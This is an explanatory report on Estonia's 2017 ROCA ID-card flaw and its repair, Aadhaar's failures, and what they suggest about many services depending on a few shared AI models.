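# What national digital identity failures teach about dependence on shared AI infrastructure

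## What are a national digital identity and shared AI infrastructure?

A national digital identity (eID) is a state-backed way to prove one's identity online and, in some countries, to sign documents. Estonia introduced its eID on a chip card in 2002, and residents now use it for tax returns, banking, health services and voting. India's Aadhaar, a number tied to a person's fingerprints, irises and face, covers more than a billion people. "Shared AI infrastructure" is a looser term, used here for the small set of large AI models, and the companies and data centres that run them, on which many otherwise unrelated organisations build their services.

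With both national digital identity and shared AI infrastructure, many services depend on a system that none of them controls. Identity systems have the longer record, including some public failures. Attackers flooded Estonian websites with traffic in 2007, researchers found a flaw in the chips of Estonia's identity cards in 2017, and Aadhaar has had leaks of personal data and failed checks that shut people out. This report examines what societies that route many functions through a few AI models can learn from those failures and the repairs that followed.

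### How an Estonian logs in and signs

A woman in Tartu wants to look up a test result on a health portal and then sign a rental contract. She has an ID card, which Estonian citizens living in the country must hold from the age of 15. The card's chip contains two secret numbers, one for logging in and one for signing, and each forms a key pair with a matching public number. Anyone can use the public key to check what the secret key has signed, and whoever holds the secret key can act as the owner. The secret keys never leave the chip, because it does all the computing with them itself, according to the University of Tartu course notes *Mobile-ID and smart cards by the example of Estonian ID-card* (2022).

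A certificate is a signed record that ties a public key to a named person. The key alone does not identify its owner. The issuer can suspend a certificate and later restore it, or revoke it permanently.

RIA's *Estonian electronic identity ecosystem* (2025), an overview from the state's Information System Authority, describes the authentication, the check that she is who she claims to be. In outline it runs like this:

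1. She puts the card in a reader, and the portal's server sends her computer a random number that it will use only once.
2. She types a short code, PIN1, and the chip signs the random number with her secret login key.
3. Her computer sends back the signature together with her certificate.
4. The server confirms that a trusted issuer made the certificate, and queries the issuer's records to see whether it is still valid.
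5. Using the public key in the certificate, the server checks that the signature fits the number it sent.

The random number stops eavesdroppers from replaying a recorded login. The portal doesn't need its own password list because the state has already established who she is.

Signing the contract takes the other key and a different code, PIN2. The contract may be too long for the card's small processor, so the software first reduces it to a hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters the text, and the chip signs the hash. The software then checks the certificate with the issuer again and saves the dated reply in the same file as the contract. Estonian law treats a signature made under a suspended certificate as invalid, so the reply is part of the evidence that the contract binds her. If she loses the card, she phones a helpline and the issuer, which cannot block only one certificate,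 blocks both.

Over 3,000 services are connected to Estonia's digital identity system, according to *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020), a master's thesis on the 2017 flaw. The figure can only be rough because, as RIA notes, Estonia keeps no register of these services. A new service needs no permit and only has to comply with the technical norms.

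### How Aadhaar differs

Aadhaar stores its reference data centrally. At enrolment, a person gives ten fingerprints, two iris scans and a facial photograph along with their name, age and address, according to India's national auditor, the CAG. When a bank or ration shop later needs to verify the person's identity, it sends their number and a new fingerprint or iris scan to the Central Identities Data Repository, where software compares them with the stored copies. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs the system, also lists a one-time code sent to the person's phone as a way to pass the check in *About Authentication*. The reply is only "yes" or "no", with no personal details, under the technical specification in UIDAI's *Aadhaar Authentication API* (2018).

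Aadhaar currently processes about 100 million authentications a day, according to IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026). Two data centres run in parallel to handle them.

To steal identities in Estonia, a thief has to get each victim's card and codes, whereas India's Aadhaar repository holds everyone's reference data in one place. Estonia can also replace a compromised key, which is impossible with a fingerprint. However, Aadhaar holders can prove their identity without carrying anything.

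Neither country follows its design strictly. According to the University of Tartu notes, a manufacturer generated some Estonian keys outside the card, in breach of its contract. Estonia also has a central dependency, because every login and signature is supposed to be checked against the issuer's records. India has been moving some checks away from the centre. Business Today's *UIDAI launches new face authentication software development kit to ease Aadhaar access* (2026) describes a kit that lets partner banks and businesses run face authentication locally.

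### Foundation models and providers

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains once and people then use for many tasks, often over the internet. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting text or other data. With the same weights, the model can then translate a letter, summarise a court judgment or write software, depending on the instructions in each request. A provider is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that runs such a model and sells access to it.

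Suppose a hospital uses AI to turn doctors' dictation into discharge letters. Its software sends the dictation and an instruction to the provider's data centre, where the model generates a letter and returns it seconds later. A bank that sorts complaints and a ministry that summarises replies to a consultation may use the same model. None of the three has a copy of it, and often they do not deal directly with the provider. The hospital may have bought its software from a firm that rents the model through a cloud company, and the doctors may not know which model drafts their letters.

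Some developers publish their models' weights, so an organisation can instead download them and run the model on its own machines, without going through the provider. Any fault in the weights would still be shared by everyone using the same file.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) observe in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that hundreds of applications can use one such model, so a bias in its output would appear in hiring, lending and content moderation alike. They call this a monoculture effect. In a wider sense, a monoculture exists whenever many decision-makers use the same model, or models that make similar errors. Concentration is a related but broader idea, that many users depend on few suppliers at any layer from chips to models.

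Their paper makes a conceptual argument that draws heavily on research into banking crises. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that make it a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Hacker and colleagues object that this threshold may miss a smaller model embedded deep in critical infrastructure while capturing a huge one that society hardly uses. For questions of dependence, how much other people have built on a model matters more than how much computing power went into training it.

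### Three ways to fail, and one way to be shut out

A shared system can stop working, keep running after it is no longer trustworthy, or leak the information it holds. Security engineers call the properties lost in these cases availability, integrity and confidentiality.

Stopping is the easiest failure to see. The 2007 attacks on Estonia are an example, though they hit websites rather than identity cards. An eID can also stop working when one small part fails. Kalu, Kamenik and Siil (2022) warned in *SPOF2.2*, an analysis for RIA, that if the service that confirms certificates goes down, generally nobody in Estonia can log in to any e-service or sign anything, even though every card and website is working. The AI equivalent is a provider's outage that halts the hospital's letters and the bank's complaints desk at the same time.

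A system can become untrustworthy without any visible sign. The 2017 flaw in Estonian identity cards could in principle have let an attacker work out an owner's secret key from the public one, yet the cards kept working as before. An AI model that someone has tampered with, or that has an undiscovered fault, would likewise keep producing fluent answers.

Reducing one of these risks can increase the other. When the certificate service doesn't respond, a website must either turn everyone away or let people in without knowing whether their certificates are still valid. Some sites avoid the live query by downloading the issuer's list of withdrawn certificates, which was published every twelve hours in 2022. Those sites can keep working during an outage, but a thief with a stolen card and its codes may still get in for some hours after the owner reports the loss. Kalu and colleagues compared four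 possible remedies and judged that reducing both risks at once is very difficult and may be impossible.

Aadhaar, which exposed its holders' data, is the example of a system that leaks what it stores. With an AI model, the data at risk includes whatever users send to it, such as the hospital's dictation. Leaks are hard to repair because an operator can restart a server or replace a key, but cannot take back an address that strangers have already seen.

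All three describe the system as a whole, but a person can be harmed even when the system is working well by any overall measure. An exclusion error occurs when someone is refused a service they are entitled to, and Aadhaar is again the main example. In an undated answer to the Parliament of India, the government attributed fingerprint failures partly to old age and manual labour, both of which wear the ridges away. In *Authentication*, a page of answers for the public, UIDAI promises that service providers "will have alternate processes" for such people, though this only states what should happen at the counter. Small error rates matter at scale. If one check in a hundred wrongly failed, 100 million checks a day would produce a million wrongful refusals. An AI model that screens benefit claims could make the same kind of error, and if every office used that model, a claimant might be wrongly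 refused at all of them.

### Some further terms

A single point of failure is a part whose failure stops everything that depends on it, like the only bridge to an island. Estonia's certificate service is close to being one. Aadhaar uses paired data centres to try to avoid having one.

Correlated failures occur together more often than they would if they were independent. For example, a second lamp in a room helps if the first one's bulb burns out, but not if the power fails. If two services each fail on one day in a hundred, independently, both will be down on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If both depend on the same supplier and fail only when it does, both will be down on one day in a hundred, or three or four days a year.

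A fallback is another way of doing the same task, ready for use when the main one fails. RIA advises Estonians to hold more than one type of eID, such as the card and the phone-based Smart-ID, in case one stops working or becomes unsafe. The advice is sound, but the types were less separate than they looked, because a single company, SK ID Solutions, maintained the certificates for all of them when RIA wrote its overview in the summer of 2025. RIA expected a second firm to take over certificates for new cards from the end of that year.

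Recovery is the return to trusted normal service, including repair, checking and notice to users. Someone who loses the keys to a shared house can quickly get back in by borrowing a housemate's, but the house has recovered only once a locksmith has changed the lock, the residents have checked that nothing is missing, and everyone has the new key.

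## What was wrong with Estonia's ID cards in 2017?

An Estonian ID card's secret keys never leave the card, so cardholders have to trust its chip to generate strong ones. In 2017 researchers from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and two partner institutions showed that the chip in about two thirds of the country's cards generated weak keys. They named the flaw ROCA, for "Return of Coppersmith's Attack", because their attack extends a method by the mathematician Don Coppersmith.

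### A shortcut in choosing primes

In 2017 the cards used RSA, a scheme for encryption and digital signatures. To make an RSA key pair, a chip chooses two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and multiplies them. The product goes into the public key. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is quicker than working out which two primes multiply to 3,233. When each prime has about 300 digits, as on the Estonian cards, no known method can recover the primes from their product in a useful time, provided that the primes are unpredictable.

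The simplest way to find a prime is to test random numbers until one is prime, but this is slow on a smart card. Infineon Technologies made the Estonian chips, and its software library instead built primes with a formula that left only part of each number to chance. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) gives speed as the most likely reason. For the shortest keys in the paper, the library drew each prime from about 2<sup>99</sup> numbers, when it should have drawn from about 2<sup>256</sup>.

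Even 2<sup>99</sup> numbers are far too many to try one by one, but the formula was the same for every key, so an attacker who knew it already knew a good deal about every prime and could use the researchers' method to work out the rest. The attacker needed only the public key, not the card. The random number generator worked properly, and every RSA key the library made had the pattern, so there was no bad batch to withdraw. Software can detect the pattern in a public key within microseconds, which helped owners check their keys but would also have helped an attacker pick targets.

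The researchers never saw Infineon's source code. Matyáš, a member of the team, recounts in *From ROCA (Fun & troubles with RSA keypairs) to improved security certification* that they set out in 2014 to compare how different products make RSA keys. They generated more than 60 million key pairs with 22 software libraries and 16 types of smart card, and found that they could often tell from a key which product had made it. They published that result in 2016, before they knew how serious the pattern in Infineon's keys was.

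Estonian keys were 2,048 bits long. Nemec and colleagues estimated that computing one such secret key would take a single processor core 140.8 years in the worst case and half that on average. (*Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, by Cybernetica, the Estonian company that worked on the repair, gives about 140 years as the expected time, but that is the worst case.) The work can easily be split among machines, so a thousand cores would finish within about seven weeks. The researchers estimated that renting Amazon servers for the job would cost about $20,000 on average and $40,000 at most.

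These figures are extrapolations, because the team did not break a 2,048-bit key chosen at random. It tested the method by generating 137,000 such keys on an affected card and breaking the 24 that would take the least effort, each within a week. Even so, the real cost soon fell below the estimate. After the first public announcement, the cryptographers Tanja Lange and Daniel Bernstein worked out a faster version in three days without seeing the paper, and in 2018 the original team doubled the speed of its own.

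At $20,000 a key, breaking one key on each of 750,000 cards would have cost $15 billion. The realistic danger was an attack on a few chosen people, such as a minister or a company director authorized to sign large contracts.

Nobody has shown that such an attack took place. RIA's first public statement, *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017), called the risk theoretical and reported no evidence of misuse. A year later the EU's network security agency, ENISA, still knew of no attacks beyond the researchers' own demonstrations, according to its *Annual Report Trust Services Security Incidents 2017* (2018). This is good evidence against widespread abuse, but weaker evidence against a few careful attacks. An attacker who has computed someone's key can log in without stealing the card, so the owner has no missing card to notice, and the login looks like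 any other.

### One library in many products

RIA first counted almost 750,000 affected cards, all issued since October 2014, in a country of 1.3 million people. The count included the cards of e-residents, foreigners to whom Estonia gives a digital identity. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) gives the figure as 800,000. Older cards, which had a different chip, and the phone-based Mobile-ID were unaffected.

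Estonia's cards were a small share of the affected devices. RIA estimated that the flaw affected a billion or more chips worldwide, while Nemec and colleagues, who had less information, estimated at least tens of millions of devices. RIA found the flaw in identity documents from several other countries, including Slovakia, Austria, Spain, Taiwan, Brazil and Malaysia. The same library was in security chips in Lenovo, HP, Toshiba and Fujitsu computers, and in tokens that staff use to log in to company networks. Across the EU, companies that issue certificates revoked about 18 million of them, according to ENISA.

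Estonia gets so much attention partly because its keys were easy to study. It ran a public directory of certificates, from which the researchers sampled about a tenth of the population. More than half of the ordinary ID cards in the sample had weak keys, as did every e-resident's card. The researchers had only a handful of documents from three other countries, and found the flaw in Slovakia's.

The library was in products certified under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which an accredited laboratory examines a product and a national body then issues a certificate. Some of these products had been certified at level 5 out of 7, with extra requirements. According to Matyáš, the laboratories checked the random numbers used in key generation and checked that a finished key did not leak while the chip was using it, but they did not examine how the chip turned the random numbers into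 primes.

Secrecy made the gap harder to notice. Nemec and colleagues report that Infineon supplied the library only as compiled code, even for certification. *sec-certs* (2023), a study of certification records, points out that the laboratories also keep their tools and results confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. The same study matched certificates with published vulnerabilities and found that products certified to stricter requirements had only slightly fewer vulnerabilities, though these tended to be less severe. Certification therefore seems to have some value, but a high certification level is poor evidence that a product has no serious flaw.

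Certification also helps to explain the spread. A card maker can write its own cryptographic software or use the chip manufacturer's, which is ready-made and includes protections against known attacks. The card's certificate then refers to the chip's, and a later product's certificate may refer to the card's. The sec-certs researchers linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to those. *Chain of trust* (2024), a later study of such references, found that over a tenth of all products certified under Common Criteria rely on about a dozen chips. Its simulations of how a flaw would spread through these references suggest that ROCA's reach was to be expected.

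Estonia might have avoided the problem. Gemalto, which made its cards, told IT Pro (*Ex-Estonian president*) that it normally used its own cryptographic software and that only one of its national eID customers had Infineon's.

### Thirty weeks without a usable warning

The researchers had a working attack on shorter keys by the end of January 2017 and emailed Infineon on 1 February. They agreed to wait eight months before going public, according to *ROCA* (2017), a summary by their research centre, CRoCS. Reuters reported in *Infineon says has fixed encryption flaw found by researchers* (2017) that Infineon confirmed it had heard from them in February.

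Some of Infineon's customers learned of the flaw that spring, before anyone had told Estonia. According to Matyáš's chronology, the first of them contacted the researchers in mid-May to verify it. In interviews that Valtna-Dvořák analysed, Estonian experts alleged that large corporate clients such as Google were already changing their cards that month.

On 20 June an Austrian e-health provider that had revoked its certificates reported the problem through the EU's incident-sharing system, and the notice went to every member state. Estonian experts read it and wrongly judged that it did not concern them. Their mistake was understandable, because the notice covered two card products and named the company that had assembled them, not Infineon. It also mentioned the relevant weakness, in a cryptographic library, but did not list the other products that contained that library.

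The sec-certs researchers later checked whether a diligent reader of the notice could have used public certification records to trace the problem to the Estonian card. The two Austrian products led back to an Infineon chip, and from there to more than a hundred other certificates. Estonia's card was not among them, because it used a different Infineon chip with the same library. A reader could have made the connection only by already knowing that the fault was in the library, not the chip. The Estonians could ask Infineon, but its representative in the country denied in June that the Austrian problem had anything to do with their cards, Valtna-Dvořák writes.

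What Gemalto told Estonia is still in dispute. Andreas Lehmann, who headed its Estonian subsidiary, wrote on LinkedIn that on 15 June he had warned both RIA and the Police and Border Guard Board, which issues the cards. He added that he understood why officials had kept quiet, with summer holidays ahead and elections in the autumn. Prime Minister Jüri Ratas denied that any notice had come on or before that date and said the contract required one in writing with a digital signature, as ERR News reported in *Ratas*. Margus Arm, who managed eID at RIA, acknowledged a phone call in ERR News' *RIA representative* but called Lehmann's hints very vague. He said Lehmann had mentioned something that "may be a problem" and promised to get back to him.

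The two versions differ less than they seem to. Both men agree they spoke on 15 June, and nobody has produced a written warning. Lehmann's post describes the flaw precisely, but he wrote it in the autumn, when the flaw was public, so it is poor evidence of what he said in June. Even if his version is right, a phone call was a strange way to report a flaw in hundreds of thousands of identity documents. According to ERR News' *Paper*, Infineon said that it had told its customers and that informing Estonia was Gemalto's job.

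In the last week of August the researchers scanned Estonia's directory and found that new certificates still had the flaw. On 30 August, thirty weeks after writing to Infineon, they wrote directly to RIA's computer emergency team. The message arrived in the team's general mailbox late in the evening. RIA checked the claim and told the public on 5 September. The full paper was due on 30 October, so RIA had until then to find a repair, and local elections with online voting would take place before that date.

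Interviewees gave Valtna-Dvořák two explanations for the suppliers' silence. Infineon may not have understood how much a small client like Estonia depended on the card, or it may have kept the flaw quiet until it had a patch, to protect its reputation and avoid helping attackers. Both could be true, and she had no evidence from inside the company to test either. The legal gaps are better documented. Estonian law did not treat making the cards as a supporting part of a vital service, so the state had only its contract to rely on. The state did not audit Gemalto until 2017, when the contract was ending.

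The EU's rules were little help either. They require companies that issue certificates or provide similar services to report a significant security breach within 24 hours of learning of it. Nobody was known to have exploited the ROCA weakness, so there was no breach to report. When Estonia sent out its own notice, some officials feared that it would force them to revoke every affected card at once, and they worded it as a threat, not an incident. ENISA praised the notice as detailed and technical, but Spain, Slovakia and Poland, which all had affected chips, did not properly understand it, according to Valtna-Dvořák's interviewees. So the vagueness of the Austrian notice can't be the whole explanation.

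### Keys made outside the card

RIA received another warning in February 2017, when Arnis Parsovs, a researcher at the University of Tartu, told it that Gemalto had apparently generated some secret keys outside the chip and copied them onto the cards. This is the breach of contract that the university's course notes mention. Parsovs suspected this after finding two cards with matching public keys. Two chips that each pick their own random primes should never pick the same pair, so the key must have come from somewhere else.

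In *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, Parsovs (2020) examined the cards' public certificates and found several cases in which different people's cards held the same secret key, so the holders could have impersonated one another. A separate manufacturing fault had corrupted the public keys in some certificates, and in one case this led to the recovery of the full secret key.

RIA did not simply believe him, and it asked Cybernetica to check only after dealing with ROCA. Researchers from Cybernetica and the University of Tartu looked for statistical marks in the public keys, much as the Czech team had done, and concluded that 74,581 cards had keys generated outside the chip. About 12,500 of them were still in use in May 2018, according to Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*, and the police had them replaced. Arne Ansper of Cybernetica thought Gemalto had probably wanted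 to save time, since a chip can need minutes to generate its keys and people were waiting at the service counters. Gemalto denied any breach. The police later sued it for €152 million, according to ERR News' *Police claim €152 million from ID card producer Gemalto*.

According to Harrik's report on Parsovs's 2021 doctoral thesis, security audits had missed for five years that keys were being generated outside the chips. Arm replied that an audit only checks whether a process meets its requirements, and cannot help if the requirements are faulty. That is a fair explanation of how certification missed ROCA, but it doesn't fit this case, because the contract plainly required each chip to generate its own keys. Parsovs also learned that in 2012 the authorities found a flaw in every card issued in 2011 and kept the details from the public. Arm said an attacker would have needed the card itself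 to exploit the flaw.

A key made outside the chip is risky because somebody with access to the machine could have kept a copy, not because the key is mathematically weak like a ROCA key. The police found no sign that anyone had done so, but Ansper said that only a very thorough investigation could settle this, and that he did not know whether one was possible.

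## How did Estonia repair the cards without shutting its services down?

Estonia kept the weak cards in use for about nine weeks after the researchers' warning, while engineers prepared an update that moved the cards to a different kind of cryptography. On 3 November 2017 it suspended the certificates of about 760,000 cards that still had the flaw. Owners could restore a suspended card from home, and by the end of March 2018 they had renewed 494,000 cards.

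### Going public with no remedy

RIA told the public on 5 September, six days after it received the warning and before it had a tested repair. Taimar Peterkop, then head of RIA, recalled in Global Government Forum's *From digital ID to the coronavirus pandemic and Russia’s invasion of Ukraine* (2023) that his staff announced the problem first and the solution once they had worked one out.

In the same announcement, RIA said it had restricted access to the public directory of certificates. This made it harder to get a stranger's public key and start computing the private key from it. The defence was only partial, because the researchers had already sampled the directory and others might have copied it. Every digitally signed contract also carries its signer's certificate, so anyone who had done business with a company director probably already had the director's public key.

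The harder decision was to leave the cards valid. According to the newspaper Vaba Eesti Sõna, a police spokesperson told reporters that a theoretical risk did not justify revoking them, and that the police would have to do so only if somebody cracked an actual card. This was a poor condition to wait for, because such an attack would have left hardly any trace.

Banks followed the state's lead. SEB, one of the country's largest banks, told customers in *Potential security risk detected in the ID-card chip and questions and answers* (2017) that it would accept the card for as long as the state considered it safe. Customers also needed a username, which was not public, and could log in four other ways: with the Smart-ID app, Mobile-ID, a PIN calculator or a printed card of codes. The bank advised them to order both phone-based methods before they needed them.

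Local elections were due in mid-October, and about 35% of Estonian voters voted online. *Security Flaw in Estonian National ID Card* (Schneier, 2017) quotes a news report that some politicians wanted to postpone the elections. Prime Minister Jüri Ratas replied that the flaw would not affect the course of the e-state and recommended Mobile-ID to those who could use it. The elections went ahead on schedule with online voting, and the cards remained valid throughout.

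The e-Governance Academy, a Tallinn foundation, explained in *How to manage massive but theoretical ID-card security risk?* that Estonia had closed none of its e-services because the risk was extremely small and not yet practical. That was roughly true in September. A foreign intelligence service could easily have afforded the attack, but anyone outside the research team would first have had to rediscover the method.

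The riskiest part of the episode was probably the period after 16 October, when the researchers published a summary of their findings and the cards stayed valid for more than two weeks. In RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card* (2017), the police said that the summary gave them no reason to suspend or revoke anything, and that renewals would start in November as planned. Yet Lange and Bernstein needed only the summary to work out their faster version of the attack.

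### Why the engineers could fix cards already in people's wallets

Cybernetica estimated that replacing every card would take at least a year. Estonia would have had to choose another chip, write and test its software, get the product certified and buy the cards before the police could start handing them out at understaffed service points. A smaller case from the following summer suggests the estimate was fair. When the police cancelled the certificates of about 11,100 cards because of a separate fault, in which keys had been made outside the chip, they had 3,300 replacements ready, according to ERR News' *Estonia cancels security certificates of 11,100 electronic ID cards*.

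Estonia could instead update the cards people already had. The engineers considered keeping RSA with keys of another length, but the chip couldn't generate 3,072-bit keys. It did support elliptic-curve cryptography, which can also be used for logins and signatures. An elliptic-curve secret key is essentially a random number, and the chip computes the public key from it, so switching would avoid the chip's flawed routine for building primes.

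Each card could therefore generate its own new keys, as the rules on legally binding signatures required. The engineers chose the P-384 curve from those on the chip, mainly because operating systems and applications supported it well. Cybernetica notes that other curves had better security properties but too little software support. The team had to decide before the researchers' paper came out, and settled on the concept quickly, mostly because there was no alternative.

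The new keys were useful only where websites could check them. Mobile-ID, which keeps its keys on a phone's SIM card, had moved to elliptic curves some years earlier, so most of the country's signing software could already handle them. Most of the time went into updating the rest, including the card's drivers for each operating system, many services' web applications and the file encryption tool. By 26 October the banks had adapted their systems but parts of the health sector had not, and RIA advised health workers to wait before renewing their cards.

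Estonia also had a way to get the update onto the cards. Since March 2016, owners with a card reader had been able to renew their certificates over the internet. According to the University of Tartu, Estonia added this function because some older certificates did not conform to the usual format. It was therefore in place eighteen months before the country needed it for a serious problem. However, about 18,000 of the vulnerable cards dated from before the system existed, and their owners had to go to the police, as ERR News reported in *18,000 people unable to update their ID cards remotely*.

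Little of this was preparation for a broken algorithm, but RIA judged that Estonia would have suffered much more, even with remote updates, if the card had not contained several cryptographic libraries. Without a second library, remote updates could not have installed a safe replacement.

### Suspending the certificates

Estonia could also suspend certificates, whereas other countries revoked theirs. Spanish police deactivated the certificates on identity cards made since April 2015, and IT Pro cited a newspaper's prediction that this could affect more than 17 million cards. The owner of a revoked card needs a new card. A suspended card also could not be used to log in or sign, so a stolen key was useless. But the update system would still accept the suspended card and give it new keys and certificates.

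The plan for suspending the certificates changed twice in under three weeks. On 16 October the police saw no need for a suspension. Ten days later, in RIA's *E-services are preparing for ID-card updating* (2017), Peterkop announced one for the second week of November. He explained that someone was more likely to develop a working attack as more affected countries and companies came forward. The researchers published their full paper at the end of October, and on 2 November the cabinet decided to suspend the certificates at midnight the next day. Ratas said the paper's publication had raised the risk to a critical level, according to ERR News.

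Owners therefore had only four days between the start of general renewal, on 31 October, and the suspension. The update system nearly failed at this point. RIA had warned that only a thousand people could use it at once, and Cybernetica later called distribution the main weak point of the repair. If each update took ten minutes, the system could have handled at most 6,000 cards an hour, so 760,000 cards would have needed more than five days of uninterrupted running. There were technical problems from the first day.

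The authorities rationed access. Peterkop said that doctors and judges who issued warrants came first. He said his staff compared the situation to a natural disaster, in which nobody can help everyone at once. The police extended their opening hours and set up weekend desks in shopping centres. Seven temporary service points in four cities renewed about 1,400 cards in one weekend, and some people queued for more than an hour, according to ERR News' *272,000 renew ID card certificates, authorities say busiest time over*. Most visitors did not regularly use the card's electronic functions, and many elderly people renewed theirs just in case.

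Repairing so many cards depended on people doing it at home. RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) reports that owners had renewed 327,000 cards, about 43% of those suspended, by 8 December. The other figures below come from ERR News, for November, and from RIA's *Half of the suspended ID-cards have been renewed* (2017), *ID-cards can be renewed until late Saturday night* (2018) and *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018).

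| Date | Cards renewed so far | From home | At police service points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 2017 | 180,000 | 144,500 | 35,000 |
| 8 December 2017 | 327,000 | – | – |
| 22 December 2017 | 352,000 | 268,000 | 84,000 |
| 28 March 2018 | 471,000 | 339,000 | 132,000 |
| 31 March 2018 (final) | 494,000 | – | – |

On 1 April the authorities permanently revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 cards that nobody had renewed. Those cards remained valid as identity and travel documents. RIA thought most of them belonged to children or older people who never logged in to anything.

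RIA also said that owners had renewed 95% of the cards in electronic use. It seems to have divided the 494,000 renewed cards by the 520,000 that people had used electronically in the previous year. This slightly overstates the share, because some of the renewed cards had hardly been used. The more useful figure is the roughly 30,000 cards that people had used online at least once and did not renew. Their owners had to apply for a new card and pay a fee to log in with one again.

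The repair did not invalidate earlier signatures, because the dated reply saved with each one lets a court establish that it was made before the flaw became known. Without that evidence, years of signed documents would have been in doubt even after the cards were repaired.

### Could Estonia simply have switched the cards off?

*When shutdown is no option* (Skierka, 2023) argues that Estonia could not shut its services down, and calls this predicament the "digital government continuity paradox". A passage quoted in *Lessons from small and highly-digitalised Estonia* (Carmichael, 2025) describes electronic identity as "an indispensable pillar of Estonia's digital society", and its failure would have had dramatic consequences for the state and much of society. The more a country builds on one identity system, the more harm a flaw in that system can do, and the harder it is for the country to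 take the simplest response and stop using it.

RIA wrote that close to 5,000 services relied on the card, and that for most of them visiting in person and signing by hand was no longer an acceptable alternative. Some systems accepted only the card. According to Valtna-Dvořák, revoking the certificates would have disrupted health care, tax services, payments and the exchange of documents within government. Cybernetica's engineers add that a shutdown would probably have pushed services towards less secure substitutes, so switching off the cards might not have been safer.

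But on 3 November Estonia suspended 760,000 of its 1.3 million cards and the e-state kept running, so the claim that shutdown was impossible is not literally true. By then, the update had been available for nine days, and Mobile-ID still worked, as did unaffected and already renewed cards. Cardholders could also reverse the suspension by spending some time updating their cards at a computer. None of that would have helped in the first week of September, when RIA had no update to offer.

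Estonia's e-services probably stayed up in November 2017 while some people could not get into them. RIA said afterwards that the flaw had no effect on the use of e-services, but this is hard to accept as it stands. RIA had told health workers on 26 October not to renew their cards yet, and eight days later the suspension covered every unrenewed card. *Management of National eID Infrastructure as a State-Critical Asset and Public-private Partnership* (Lips, Tsap and colleagues, 2023) reports that doctors could not log in to look up patients or issue prescriptions in 2017, though it does not say how many doctors were affected or for how long.

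Skierka's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about timing. Estonia could switch the cards off once it had a substitute, and it accepted two months of risk to get one. If the chip had supported only RSA, the government would have had to choose between vulnerable cards and no cards for a year or more.

### What the people who ran the response said

RIA commissioned Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) to study the episode. Between February and April 2018, its researchers held 32 interviews with 41 people closely involved, from ministries, the police, RIA, the certificate company SK ID Solutions and Cybernetica. Valtna-Dvořák's thesis is a later analysis of the same interviews.

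According to the interviewees, officials largely improvised the response. Estonia had an emergency law and a plan for cyber emergencies, and its agencies held regular exercises, but nobody used the plan. Because no one was known to have broken a card, officials classed the flaw as a risk that had not materialised and worked to an informal plan, which one interviewee called a "this-is-not-a-crisis" protocol. Another asked what the exercises were for if everyone did something completely different when a real problem arose.

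Improvisation worked because the people involved knew one another and were willing to work far beyond normal hours. Private companies also offered to help. Peterkop gives a similar explanation and adds that he had enlarged RIA's identity team from two people to 15 before the flaw appeared. Valtna-Dvořák doubts that a larger state could rely on the same method.

No institution was clearly in charge of electronic identity. The Interior Ministry and the police issued the cards and managed the identity data, while the economy ministry and RIA managed the technology. The police and RIA complained that Estonia had no policy for electronic identity, but other interviewees thought the general internal security plan was enough. Several interviewees wanted RIA to take the lead because it already did most of the work.

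The interviews are good evidence of how the agencies worked together but weaker evidence of how well the response served the public, because the interviewees were judging their own work and the agency that led the response paid for the study. The interviewees did not include a nurse or shopkeeper whose card had stopped working.

In May 2018 RIA published four recommendations of its own:

- **Warnings:** Countries should close the gaps in how they share information about flaws that nobody has yet exploited, because the existing channels were designed for incidents with proven damage.
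- **Continuity:** Services should have electronic alternatives to the ID card.
- **Procurement:** Governments that buy globally used technology can't fix it alone, so they should combine their influence when they develop, buy and certify it.
- **Openness:** The public, the media and companies need to take part in handling a flaw in basic infrastructure.

Cybernetica advised the state to expand its capacity to update and replace cards, and to pay suppliers in advance to be ready for emergencies. It also recommended planning for a change of algorithm, possibly to one that did not exist yet.

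### What changed afterwards

Estonia went furthest in building alternatives. Mobile-ID gained 26,000 users during the crisis, bringing the total to 160,000. Smart-ID, which fewer services accepted in 2017, now has the same legal status as the card. According to Lips and colleagues, the Emergency Act has treated digital identification and signing as part of the state's critical infrastructure since 2018.

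These alternatives protect people from a flaw in the card, but they have other weaknesses. Dozens of Mobile-ID and Smart-ID users lost money every month to phishing, in which criminals trick people into approving a login or payment, according to Harrik's 2021 report on Parsovs's thesis. Parsovs considered the card far superior in several respects. For years, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID also relied on the same certificate company as the card.

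In April 2018 the cabinet asked for a long-term strategy, and RIA produced a white paper on identity management, *Valge Raamat Identiteedihaldus ja isikut tõendavad dokumendid 1.0* (2018). It says that the field had for years developed largely by chance and without a clear aim. It sets out principles and leaves the choice of technology to later plans. It also says that card makers were merging into a few large firms, which leaves a small state with fewer suppliers. Estonia could not reform EU warning systems or chip certification by itself, and the recommendations on warnings and procurement depended on other governments.

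Peterkop says that people used their cards more after the crisis than before, because months of news coverage had taught them what the card could do, and he takes this as a sign that trust survived. Parsovs found that the authorities did not investigate incidents thoroughly enough and that very similar ones recurred. Both can be right, since people may trust a system whose operators keep repeating mistakes. Carmichael, who studied four Estonian crises from the 2007 attacks to the war in Ukraine, concludes that officials drew on earlier experience, but that crises rush decisions, so governments should plan in quieter times.

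In a smaller withdrawal on 9 December 2026, more than 9,000 people will lose the certificates on their digi-ID, a card that works only online. Nearly 19,500 e-residents are affected too, as Tähismaa (2026) reports in *Politsei*. The police have found no security flaw in these cards. The cards are being withdrawn because the EU's revised identity regulation, eIDAS 2.0, tightened the conditions for certification, and the police's contractor could not renew the certification of chips in cards already issued. The chips found to have a serious flaw in 2017, by contrast, were certified.

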